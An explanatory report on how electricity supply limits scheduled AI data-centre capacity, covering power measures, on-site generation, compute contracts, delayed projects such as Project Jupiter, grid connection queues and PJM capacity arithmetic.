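# Electric power as a limit on scheduled AI computing capacity, and why some developers build their own generation equipment

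## What scheduled AI compute is and how it gets its electricity

Scheduled AI compute is computing capacity that a company has contracted for, or has publicly set a date for, but that is not yet running. Its buyers are mostly AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026). They buy the use of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, which are installed in data centres by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Developers often sign contracts years before the chips start running. In 2025 and 2026, some of the capacity came late because the chips were ready before the electricity was.

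An AI developer usually gets its electricity through several other companies. OpenAI, for example, buys computing capacity from Oracle, a cloud company that runs large numbers of computers and sells their use. A cloud company often leases the building from a data centre builder such as Crusoe, which finds the land, puts up the halls and arranges the power. The builder asks the local utility for a connection to the public grid, or hires a firm to run generators beside the building. Nvidia sells the GPUs, and GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi sell large turbines.

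Each link has its own contract and date. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put OpenAI's contracted spending with Oracle on two sites in Texas and New Mexico at more than $150 billion. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. They report that on some sites Oracle signs one contract for the building and another for the power, so it risks paying for a finished building with no electricity or a power plant with no data center to supply.

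SpaceX trains its own models, owns data centres, builds power plants for them and rents computing to rivals. Google agreed in June 2026 to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs from October at $920 million a month, according to Live Trading News' *SpaceX* (2026). From June until October, those GPUs were a clear example of scheduled compute.

Companies now measure blocks of scheduled AI compute in gigawatts (one gigawatt, or GW, is 1,000 megawatts) at least as often as in chips. A site will house several generations of chips over its life, each with different power needs, and the electricity supply limits all of them.

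### What a gigawatt can mean

Two companies can both describe a site as "one gigawatt" and mean quite different things. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself draws: GPUs, ordinary processors, networking and storage. Gross power is everything the site draws, including cooling and the losses in transformers and cables. Engineers call the ratio between them power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

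gross power = IT power × PUE

At a PUE of 1.2, a site with 100 MW of IT power draws 120 MW gross.

SpaceX's quarterly report to the US securities regulator uses the term "nameplate compute draw", which Live Trading News describes as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the power draw of each. The figure includes idle chips at their full power draw, so a site can have a high nameplate draw without enough electricity to run every chip at once.

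Energised capacity is the power a site can draw today, which can be far below both the promised supply and the capacity of the equipment on site. Colossus 2, the larger of SpaceX's two computing sites around Memphis, Tennessee, had about 0.4 GW of supply in January 2026 and planned to have 2.4 GW by the end of the year, according to the Russian-language ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*. The site has 89 gas turbines that can produce roughly 2.5 GW, but its permits allow only 1.24 GW of its own generation.

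Public targets mix these measures. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reported that Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave investors a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling on an August 2026 call. He also said he expected compute at the end of 2027 to be closer to 10 GW than to 5. Live Trading News treats these figures as one target measured at two points, the plant and the chip, but that explains only part of the gap. At a PUE of 1.2, 10 GW of chips need 12 GW in total. The other 8 GW would have to be spare capacity, room for later chips, or optimism in the target. Musk said delays might reduce the 20 GW to about 15.

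### From chips to megawatts: Colossus 1

Colossus 1, SpaceX's first site, occupies a former appliance factory in south Memphis. Musk listed its chips in a post on 25 September 2026: 150,000 of Nvidia's H100, 50,000 of the closely related H200 and 30,000 of the newer GB200, which makes 230,000. Press accounts put the site's power at "more than 300 megawatts". Dividing one by the other gives

300,000 kW ÷ 230,000 chips ≈ 1.3 kW a chip.

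The 300 MW figure may not include cooling. Nvidia rates the H100 and H200 at up to 700 watts each, so those 200,000 chips alone can draw 140 MW, or 47% of the total, without counting any GB200s. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of findings from an independent research institute, puts the GPUs' share of all power in AI data centres at about 40%. So either the true figure is well above 300 MW, or 300 MW is closer to IT power than to gross power. If it is IT power, a PUE of 1.2 brings the gross draw to about 360 MW, or 1.6 kW a chip.

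SpaceX's own wording is consistent with reading the figure as IT power. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June ahead of its stock market listing, lists about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, with additional power capacity for running the data centres. Subtracting 0.3 GW for Colossus 1 leaves about 0.7 GW for Colossus 2.

Reports of Anthropic's lease give different chip counts. Several outlets reported that Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 GPUs, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX told investors in a filing that the agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The figures are compatible because, as Robonomics' *SpaceX* calculates, a customer with all 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 must have another 95,000 at Colossus 2. The filing implies a price of about $3,800 per GPU each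 month, while dividing the whole price by the Colossus 1 chips alone gives about $5,700.

The 1.3 kW figure is also too low for newer hardware. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of nameplate compute for 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). On 25 September, Musk said Colossus 2 had 550,000 newer GPUs (GB200 and GB300), with another 220,000 due to be fully operational the following week. If the company had already installed those, 770,000 chips share the 1.4 GW left after subtracting Colossus 1's 300 MW, or 1.8 kW each. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, Tom's Hardware estimated that 8.6 GW would hold between 2.09 and 2.39 million GPUs, or roughly 4 kW each. The 300 MW that powers 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 would therefore power about 165,000 Colossus 2 chips and perhaps 75,000 Vera Rubin chips.

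### Four ways to supply a site

The electricity meter sits where a site's wires meet the grid's wires. Power plants and lines on the grid's side are in front of the meter, while generators, batteries and switchgear on the site's side are behind it, so the industry calls on-site generation "behind-the-meter" power. Sites with this kind of power vary widely in how much they depend on the grid, and Holbrook and colleagues sort sites into four arrangements.

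In the grid-supplied arrangement, the public network carries the whole load and any generators on site are for backup only.

A grid-parallel site draws on both the grid and its own plant. How much this protects the site depends on the size of the plant and the import limit, which is the most power the site may take from the grid. The table shows three cases from Holbrook and colleagues for a 1,000 MW data centre. The last column follows from the same numbers, assuming the site can disconnect from the grid and keep running.

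| Case | Own plant | Import limit | If the whole plant stops | If the grid fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | Grid covers the full load | 750 MW short |
| Plant-led, full connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Grid covers the full load | Plant covers the full load |
| Plant-led, small connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 750 MW short | Plant covers the full load |

A developer could truthfully describe any of the three data centres as "grid-connected with on-site power", but the one with the small grid connection loses three quarters of its supply if its on-site plant trips.

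An export-only site has its own power plant and may sell surplus power to the grid, but has no right to buy power from it for the data centre. The site is still connected to the grid through the plant, so it shares the grid's frequency (the rate at which alternating current cycles, 60 times a second in the United States) and is affected by grid disturbances.

An off-grid site has no working grid connection. The largest that Holbrook and colleagues describe is OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which was close to starting up in September 2026. It has 1.4 GW of IT power and more than five hundred gas engines of 4.25 MW each. Together the engines can generate at least 2.1 GW, or 1.5 times the IT power. The extra capacity has to cover cooling, losses and engines that are out of service.

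A data centre can also connect directly to a power station that already serves the public, but its supply then comes with conditions. In May 2026 Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. At full load the data centre would leave only 339 MW of the plant's output for everyone else. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, says that both arrangements of this type approved by then set the same requirements. When ERCOT gives the instruction, the data centre must cut consumption or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

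Sites change how they get electricity as they grow. Bridge power is on-site generation that a site uses until it is connected to the grid, after which the generators can become the backup. Colossus 1 used bridge power. SpaceX told investors that it had started both Memphis sites almost entirely on generation it built itself, and that a dedicated gas plant would remain the main supply for Colossus 2, with grid power added over time.

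By late 2026 Colossus 2 was a grid-parallel site, with 1.24 GW of permitted turbines and, as ServerNews reported, about 1.2 GW from the grid, for a total of about 2.44 GW. Musk's schedule would take the site to 1.21 million GPUs by late December "if we get lucky". At 1.8 kW a chip and a PUE of 1.2, they would need about 2.6 GW. SemiAnalysis separately estimated a possible shortfall of more than 300 MW, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. ServerNews expected batteries and perhaps more outside power to cover the shortfall, though batteries can only shift energy from one hour to another.

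Three kinds of machine do most of the generating on site:

- A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft; the aeroderivative type is a jet engine adapted for the ground.
- A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders and drives a generator with pistons, as a car engine drives wheels.
- A fuel cell turns gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without a flame.

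Google is using 930 MW of aeroderivative turbines at an off-grid campus in Armstrong County and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

### How large the sites are

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Slower growth would be one sign that power is holding sites back. Epoch's database, as Live Trading News read it on 6 October 2026, listed 1,632 MW of live IT power at Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, out of a planned 5 GW. Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana had 910 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was due to reach 2,263 MW by May 2028. The Abilene, Texas, site of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026. All the world's AI data centres together had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to New York State's peak demand.

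SpaceX's totals show how quickly one company can add capacity, though they cover its whole fleet and so are not comparable with figures for single sites. SpaceX (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it had 1.4 GW of nameplate compute at 30 June 2026, up from 1.0 GW three months earlier and 0.4 GW a year earlier. In August it told investors that it expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year, and at the end of September its total was 1.7 GW.

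Its plans beyond that are progressively less firm. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) counted 3.6 GW under construction and more than 9 GW at sites they could identify, against a company target of about 13 GW in 2027. They think the target is possible, though by their count about 4 GW of it had no identified site in November 2026.

On-site generation still powers only a small part of the industry. SemiAnalysis expected it to supply about 3 GW of IT power in the United States by the end of 2026. The firm also counted binding orders with manufacturers for another 75 GW of generating equipment meant for AI sites, but no outside body publishes a check on that count.

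## Checking what a compute contract promises and how delivery fails

A contract for scheduled compute divides the capacity into phases, sets a delivery date for each, and specifies who pays if a phase is late. Press announcements usually give only the total capacity. Most of the contracts are private, so outsiders infer the terms from securities filings, earnings calls, permit applications and pipeline regulators' public files.

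### The terms that decide who pays for a delay

Sellers count capacity in two ways. Contracted power is everything a company has signed for, while active power is a common name for energised capacity. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, forecasts 1.7 GW of active power for the end of 2026.

A campus's first phase can also be much smaller than its announced total. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the example of Cloudburst, which announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025. The company scheduled only 50 MW for 2026, first for the third quarter and later for the fourth. In June 2026, builders had not started on the shell. Some public estimates counted the whole 1.2 GW as 2026 capacity, 24 times what the company had promised for that year.

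Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. Lenders want long commitments from creditworthy buyers before they finance a site, and this clause gives them one. If the site is late, the event that starts the payments determines who bears the cost of the delay. If payments start on a calendar date, or when the builder finishes the hall, the buyer can be paying for computers it cannot switch on. If they start when the hall has power and has passed its tests, the builder receives no payments until then.

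An exit right lets the buyer cancel a phase that runs later than an agreed limit. It protects the buyer's money better than the buyer's schedule, because a buyer that cancels must find another site with power. By September 2026 the makers of large turbines had no delivery slots left before 2030, so a replacement site could easily be ready later than the one the buyer gave up.

Penalties for delay are usually rent credits or a fixed sum for each late day. Holbrook and colleagues find that utilities' contracts are less binding than contracts for on-site power and carry fewer penalties for late delivery or outages. Firms such as VoltaGrid sell electricity from generators they own and run, with guaranteed capacity and uptime. Such a guarantee is worth only as much as the seller could pay if several sites failed at once.

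The buyer's risk also depends on how many contracts it signs. SpaceX builds both the data centre and the power plant, so it cannot hold an outside supplier responsible if one is ready before the other. Some data centre builders include the on-site plant in their price, which often exceeds $20 million per megawatt as a result. Where Oracle has separate contracts for the building and the power, it must keep paying under one even if the other is delayed.

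To estimate the size of the risk, suppose a 100 MW phase costs $20 million per megawatt, including its power plant. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 million per megawatt, which leaves about $15 million per megawatt for the building. Suppose also that the tenant pays the owners of the plant and the building 10% of what each one cost every year.

| | Building | Power plant |
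|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Monthly payment | $12.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Wasted if the other is six months late | $75 million | $25 million |

A delay in getting power costs this tenant three times as much as a delay in finishing the building. Under a single contract whose payments start when the computers can run, the tenant would owe nothing during either delay.

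A penalty that refunds the rent would leave a developer with most of its loss. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 470 MW, if its chips at Colossus 1 share 300 MW and those at Colossus 2 draw 1.8 kW each. That is about $2.7 million per megawatt each month, which makes 100 MW of compute worth about $1.6 billion over six months. That amount is about twenty times the wasted rent, though it covers the chips as well as the building and power.

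### Capacity that already runs and capacity that does not

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 carried little delivery risk because SpaceX had been running the site long before the deal. A buyer of running capacity can read the meter and test the computers before it commits. SpaceX had also dealt with faults that the operator of a new site has yet to find. For example, the chips' power draw had jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so SpaceX had installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth it. The remaining power risk is interruption, such as from a failed generator or a grid emergency. The chips at Colossus 2 need a separate check because SpaceX was still adding power there in late 2026.

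Oracle has promised OpenAI capacity at its Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico, but none exists yet. On 10 June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, although the power plant had no air permit and the pipeline that would fuel it had no approved route. OpenAI had nothing to meter or test, and its delivery date depended on regulators and contractors it did not control.

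### Denton: permits, redesign and construction

Core Scientific was preparing data centres for CoreWeave at several sites, including one in Denton, Texas. With its results for the third quarter of 2024, it told investors that it would "begin delivery of powered infrastructure" by the end of June 2025. The statement covered all the CoreWeave sites and gave no number of megawatts, so delivering one small hall at any of them would have met it.

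Three months later Core Scientific said it would deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. It also planned to add 70 MW at Denton, and it disclosed permitting problems that it said it had resolved with CoreWeave. A redesign of the site's infrastructure, which followed design problems with Nvidia's GB200, also caused delays. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, the company blamed weather and construction for further delays. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed.

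On 29 October 2025 a satellite image of Denton showed several buildings without chillers, which remove the chips' heat. A hall without chillers cannot run a full load of GPUs, however much electricity it has. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target and warned its clients before CoreWeave reported its results. SemiAnalysis sells such warnings and advertises the ones that come true, but the image supports this one. None of the causes Core Scientific named was a shortage of electricity.

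### New Jersey: equipment and commissioning

Nebius, another cloud company, hired DataOne to build a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. It planned to finish the first phase in four months by using precast concrete and factory-built sections. The table compares the dates DataOne gave in March 2025 with those SemiAnalysis worked out from company statements and satellite images.

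| Capacity | Promised for | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | about October 2025 |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW | end of 2025 | about 25 MW running in mid-December |

An executive on the project posted that late deliveries from a few suppliers had stretched the four months to six. The shell went up quickly, but fitting the cooling, electrical and plumbing systems took much longer. In September 2025 the executive said the 50 MW building would soon be ready, but in mid-December workers were still installing the chillers for its second half.

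Phased delivery dates let a buyer calculate how much promised capacity it did not receive. If each date means the end of the month, Nebius would have received 200 megawatt-months of capacity between August and December 2025 under the March plan (25 MW for two months, then 50 MW for three). It received about 50. Under a take-or-pay clause with calendar dates, a customer would also have paid for the roughly 150 megawatt-months that were not delivered.

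Knuhtsen and colleagues still call ten or eleven months very fast for a building of this kind. DataOne's forecast was the weak part, and a buyer could have discounted it the day it came out by checking the company's record.

The campus later had power problems too, when permitting delays forced a change from engines or turbines to less polluting fuel cells, according to Holbrook and colleagues. For its first on-site plant in the United States, Nebius signed a ten-year agreement for 328 MW from Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells for data centres. Because phases of the same site can be late for different reasons, a buyer has to judge each one separately.

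### Project Jupiter: power itself

Project Jupiter is in Santa Teresa, in far southern New Mexico. Oracle leads the project, which is to supply OpenAI with 1.3 GW of IT power. STACK Infrastructure is building the data centre, and Yucca Growth Infrastructure is developing the power plant. The campus depends entirely on that plant, so it cannot open on grid power before the plant is ready.

The project began in February 2025, when the state's governor signed a memorandum with a new Texas company, BorderPlex Digital Assets, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney's legal threats* (2026). On 19 September 2025, Doña Ana County's commissioners approved $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for the project. The New Mexico Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, sued the county, alleging that it had broken the state's open-meetings law. In the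 same month, a company that SemiAnalysis takes to be an Oracle subsidiary signed an agreement with the pipeline firm Transwestern under which the pipeline would be in service by 15 August 2026.

On 17 November 2025 the developers applied for air permits for two gas plants, East and West. A gas plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year faces a much longer federal review. Running at full capacity all year, East could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides and West 388, so the developers proposed limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. In December the state's Environment Department replied that it could not enforce limits so close to 250 tons. The developers lowered both to 245 tons, and in January 2026 the department accepted the applications as complete.

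The developers did not yet know which turbines they would get. West alone needed 54, for about 1,677 MW. In a public filing, they wrote that 34 turbines would be a combination of one GE model and one Mitsubishi model, "depending on availability for purchase". Buyers were then waiting years for new turbines, so this phrase was an early sign that the plant's date was not firm.

Transwestern applied on 29 January 2026, six and a half months before the contract date, to build the pipeline, called Green Chile. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a line 17.77 miles long and 24 inches wide. Transwestern sought fast-track approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines. On 20 March the State Land Office refused to let the line cross state trust land. Three days later the Environment Department, which had received about 7,155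 public comments on the two gas plants, ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July. In April FERC staff protested the fast-track request because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off on the route.

On 27 April the developers withdrew both turbine applications and applied for a plant of Bloom fuel cells instead. Oracle (2026) presented the change as a way to cut emissions and water use. Planned nitrogen oxide emissions fell to about 37 tons a year, 92% below the turbine design, and the developers no longer had to find turbines. The fuel cells still needed the pipeline because they run on the same gas.

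Transwestern did not resolve the staff's objection within its 30 days, and FERC opened a full review on 15 May. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM approves Green Chile gas pipeline for New Mexico data center* reported that the federal Bureau of Land Management had approved a right of way across about 16 miles of federal land. The disputed state land can therefore be no more than about two miles of the route. Transwestern nonetheless told FERC in sworn filings that it had no workable alternative. In June, eight days after Oracle repeated its 2027 date, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the campus would get its first power in 2029.

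In July the state's land commissioner refused the pipeline a second time, and Oracle said the project was still on schedule, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*. On 14 August Transwestern gave FERC a new in-service date of 1 February 2027. The contract date passed the next day with no approved route.

The air permit stalled a week later. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, argued before the New Mexico Supreme Court that a hearing on the power plant was premature while its pipeline lacked approval. The court paused the proceeding on 23 August. The hearing officer had stepped down the night before, after opponents accused him of bias towards the developer (Salas, *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*, 2026). Yucca asked the court to let the lawyers keep filing papers. The state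 had until 23 November to decide on the permit, and Yucca's lawyers wrote that a long pause could make that date "impossible to meet" (KANW, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*, 2026). The justices refused Yucca's request on 1 September. On 17 September they rejected the challenges and lifted the pause, without giving reasons.

SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast by then. In June it had forecast first power in 2029. On 10 September, Holbrook and colleagues estimated that the first gas would arrive in April or May 2027 and that the plant would reach its full 2.45 GW in mid-2028, before the June forecast had it producing any power. The main development between the two forecasts was that FERC had moved unusually fast. Holbrook and colleagues still doubted Transwestern's February date. FERC had not approved any of the 33 comparable projects they tracked until public comment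 closed, and it had never issued a comparable certificate as quickly as that date required. Even on their estimate, Oracle would have one to three months of its first-half 2027 window left when the gas arrived.

In October, FERC's staff found that the pipeline would have no significant environmental effects, and twelve states urged the commission to approve it, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. New Mexico's attorney general objected that the staff had left out the emissions of the data centre's power plant, the pipeline's only customer, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026).

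In the same month Oracle changed the design of the power plant again, saying the change would cut emissions by about 35%. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) describes a plant with 2,462 MW of fuel cells, of which Bloom would use only 1,600 MW. The campus needs about that much, since 1.3 GW of IT power at a PUE of 1.2 comes to 1.56 GW. Opponents asked why the company would build the other 862 MW. Spare cells for repairs would account for some of it, but the total is 1.9 times the IT power, compared with about 1.5 times at OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County. Opponents also criticized the emissions estimate, which Bloom had made by testing one 65 kW cell and multiplying the result by 37,800.

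State lawyers wrote on 22 October that the revised application was "not ready for primetime". On 3 November the Environment Department and the developers jointly asked to cancel the hearing, by then set to start on 7 December. The developers had not asked for a delay before. The buildings already standing on the campus had no power. The department said it could not estimate how long its review would take.

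The decision deadline of 23 November passed without a hearing, and by early December no decision on the permit had been reported. Green Chile was not among the five gas projects that FERC approved together in November, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects*. The permit decision will now probably fall to Governor-elect Deb Haaland's administration, since she will choose the head of the Environment Department. In September she promised to pause new large data centre projects on her first day in office, according to KSFR's *Haaland defends position on data centers* (2026). Legislators expect bills for a moratorium and an outright ban in the session that starts on 19 January, according to KRWG's *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation* (2026). A pause on new projects might not cover a campus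 already under construction, but the state could still refuse its power plant a permit.

The September forecast now looks optimistic. It came out before the October redesign, and the plant needs the permit as well as the gas. If the pipeline opened in May 2027 while the department was still reviewing the plant, the plant could not use the gas. There is too little evidence to estimate a new date for first power, but Oracle's first-half 2027 delivery would need approvals for both the pipeline and the plant within a few months.

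### A checklist for telling power delays from other delays

A useful test is whether the computers could run if full power reached the site tomorrow. At Denton in October 2025, computers in the buildings without chillers could not have run even with full power. In New Jersey that December, about 25 MW of the promised 100 MW could have. At Jupiter, the lack of power is plainly holding back the finished buildings, but other work may also remain. A photograph in Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) showed crews still working near the cooling equipment in late October.

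A power delay can hide a construction delay, because nobody notices unfinished cooling in a hall that has no electricity. A buyer should therefore check every row below for each phase, even after finding one cause of delay. Permits need particular care because a late building permit and a late generator permit have different remedies.

| Question | Points to a power delay | Points to another delay |
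|---|---|---|
| What do satellite images show? | Finished halls with chillers, but no working substation or power plant | Unfinished shells, or roofs without chillers |
| Which permit is late? | Air permit for generators, or a pipeline approval | Building permit or local zoning |
| Has the seller bought the generators? | Models still open, no delivery slots | Named models on site or with delivery dates |
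| Can enough fuel reach the site? | Pipeline has a contract date but no approved route | Gas is already available at the site |
| Has the utility connected the site? | Utility has moved its date, or allows less power than the phase needs | Connection works and the site draws less than its limit |
| What reasons does the seller give investors? | Grid works, gas supply, generator permits | Weather, late suppliers, chip redesign, testing |
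| Whose date moved first? | The utility's, pipeline company's or generator maker's | The data centre builder's |

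## Setting the chip schedule against the grid schedule

On any date, a site's computing capacity is limited by the power its installed chips can draw or the power the site can deliver to them, whichever is smaller.

running IT power = the lesser of (installed chips × draw per chip) and (energised capacity ÷ PUE)

A chip counts as installed only if its hall has working cooling, so the halls without chillers at Denton would have counted as zero.

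If SpaceX met Musk's schedule for December 2026, power would limit computing capacity at Colossus 2 more than the number of chips would. The site's supply could run about 1.13 million of the planned 1.21 million GPUs at full power. SpaceX would have to leave the other 80,000 or so off, or run all the GPUs at slightly below full power.

The comparison also works with dates. A site needs both its chips and its building before it can use any power, so the later of the two sets the date on which it is ready:

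gap = date of power − the later of (date of chips, date of building)

### A timeline for a 1 GW site

*The sprint* (2026), by analysts at the Dutch bank Rabobank, puts the construction of a data centre at 12 to 24 months and a grid connection at 36 to 84 months. Part of its evidence for the second range is indirect, because the average it cites of about five years from joining the queue to starting operation is for power plants, not customers. Its most direct evidence comes from AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio. In late 2025 the utility said that it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data centre load in its territory before the last quarter of 2031, a wait of about six years, which is within the bank's range.

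The transformers that connect power plants to the grid now have a lead time of three to four years, compared with about 18 months in the past, according to *US Grid Constraints*, another SemiAnalysis study (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). The study also lists large transformers and high-voltage breakers among the parts that delay data centre connections.

Suppose a developer wants a site with 1 GW of IT power, which needs 1,200 MW gross. It starts construction, asks the utility for a connection and orders transformers for its own substation, all on the same day. The builders finish half the site in month 18 and the rest in month 24, and the developer has timed its chips to arrive as each half is finished. The transformers take 42 months. Once they are in place, the utility can supply 300 MW over its existing lines.

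The remaining 900 MW needs upgrades elsewhere on the network, and the utility orders the equipment for them only after finishing its studies. If the studies take 18 months and the equipment another 42, full power arrives in month 60.

| Month | Chips ready (IT MW) | Energised (gross MW) | Supply available to chips (IT MW) | Running (IT MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
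| 42 | 1,000 | 300 | 250 | 250 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first hall waits 24 months for any power, and the whole site waits 36 months for full power. At the extremes of Rabobank's ranges, the gap could be as short as 12 months, if construction is slow and the grid connection is fast, or as long as 72 months.

The gap depends heavily on the assumption that everything starts on the same day. In this example, a developer that had applied for power three years before breaking ground would have no gap, so an early place in the grid queue is valuable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $4.75 billion for the energy developer Intersect Power, and Rabobank's analysts think it was partly buying control of sites and their route to a grid connection.

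### Why a connection takes years

The utility's engineers first model whether the new load would overload any line or transformer in normal operation, and whether the system would stay stable after a fault. Then they plan the upgrades and estimate their cost. In Texas, each transmission company used to study one project at a time, and ERCOT then reviewed each request separately. When a nearby project changed size or dropped out, the engineers often had to repeat the work, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* (2026).

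Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of requests from large customers in June 2026, nearly 89% of it from data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). By August the total had passed 474 GW, while the record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A developer can request power in several places and build in only one, and engineers cannot easily tell which request is real.

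ERCOT sorted the queue in September, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the result:

| Category | Projects | GW | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 | Mature enough to need no further study |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | ERCOT studies it and allocates what the grid can carry |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 | Must wait for a later group |

ERCOT excluded about 61% of the capacity it sorted. Not all of that capacity is speculative, since a real project can miss a deadline. But the remaining 194 GW was still more than twice the state's record demand, so removing speculative projects from the queue does not make room for all the others.

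Equipment delays cause many of the missed dates. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility tells a data centre operator that it can supply, say, 500 MW in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades will not be available sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, while the customer increasingly has to post letters of credit or promise minimum payments before the utility will build anything. Switch, a data centre company, arranged a letter-of-credit facility of several billion dollars in 2026 to back such obligations.

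Finally, the grid needs power plants as well as wires. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas generation a year in 2026 and 2027. Some approved plants are also never built. PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Since 2020, developers in its region have cancelled about 24 GW of generation projects after signing full connection agreements, mainly because of permit refusals, late equipment and failed financing.

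### The headroom sum for PJM

Headroom is the capacity a region has left for new customers after it has covered its existing ones and kept a reserve:

headroom = supply − peak demand − required reserve

All three terms have to be in the same unit. PJM measures a power plant's capacity in two ways. Installed capacity is roughly the most a plant can produce. Firm capacity, which PJM calls "unforced" capacity, is the smaller amount it counts on in the hours when the system is most at risk.

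Each year PJM holds an auction in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, running from June to May. For 2028/29 it forecast a peak demand of 165,954 MW and wanted a reserve of 20%, or 33,191 MW. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 8,716 MW of installed capacity, which implies a supply of 190,429 MW:

190,429 − 165,954 − 33,191 = −8,716 MW

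PJM's headline figure is smaller because it counts only firm capacity. To get the requirement, PJM multiplies the peak by 1.20 for the reserve and then by about 78%, the average share of installed capacity that it counts as firm. Together, the two steps multiply the peak by 0.9401. The next table uses the earlier auction's inputs from PJM's *2027/2028 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025) and PJM's later account of its shortfall.

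| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak demand | 164,579 MW | 165,954 MW |
| Firm capacity required per MW of peak | 0.926 | 0.9401 |
| Firm capacity required | 152,400 MW | 156,013 MW |
| Firm capacity procured | 145,777 MW | 149,182 MW |
| Shortfall | 6,517 MW | 6,831 MW |

Plain subtraction in the 2027/28 column gives 6,623 MW. PJM lowers this by 106.5 MW because some customers had promised to cut their power use when prices rose.

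Subtracting the peak directly from firm capacity mixes the units and gives a false shortfall of almost 17 GW for 2028/29. Press accounts often report only the 138,318 MW bought in the auction. This omits 10,864 MW from utilities that supply their own customers outside the auction, which adds another false 11 GW or so to the deficit.

The next auction, for 2029/30, was scheduled for December 2026. PJM raised its peak forecast to 171,916 MW and the requirement to 158,712 MW, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). If the auction and the self-supplying utilities provide only as much firm capacity as they did for 2028/29, the shortfall will grow to about 9,500 MW.

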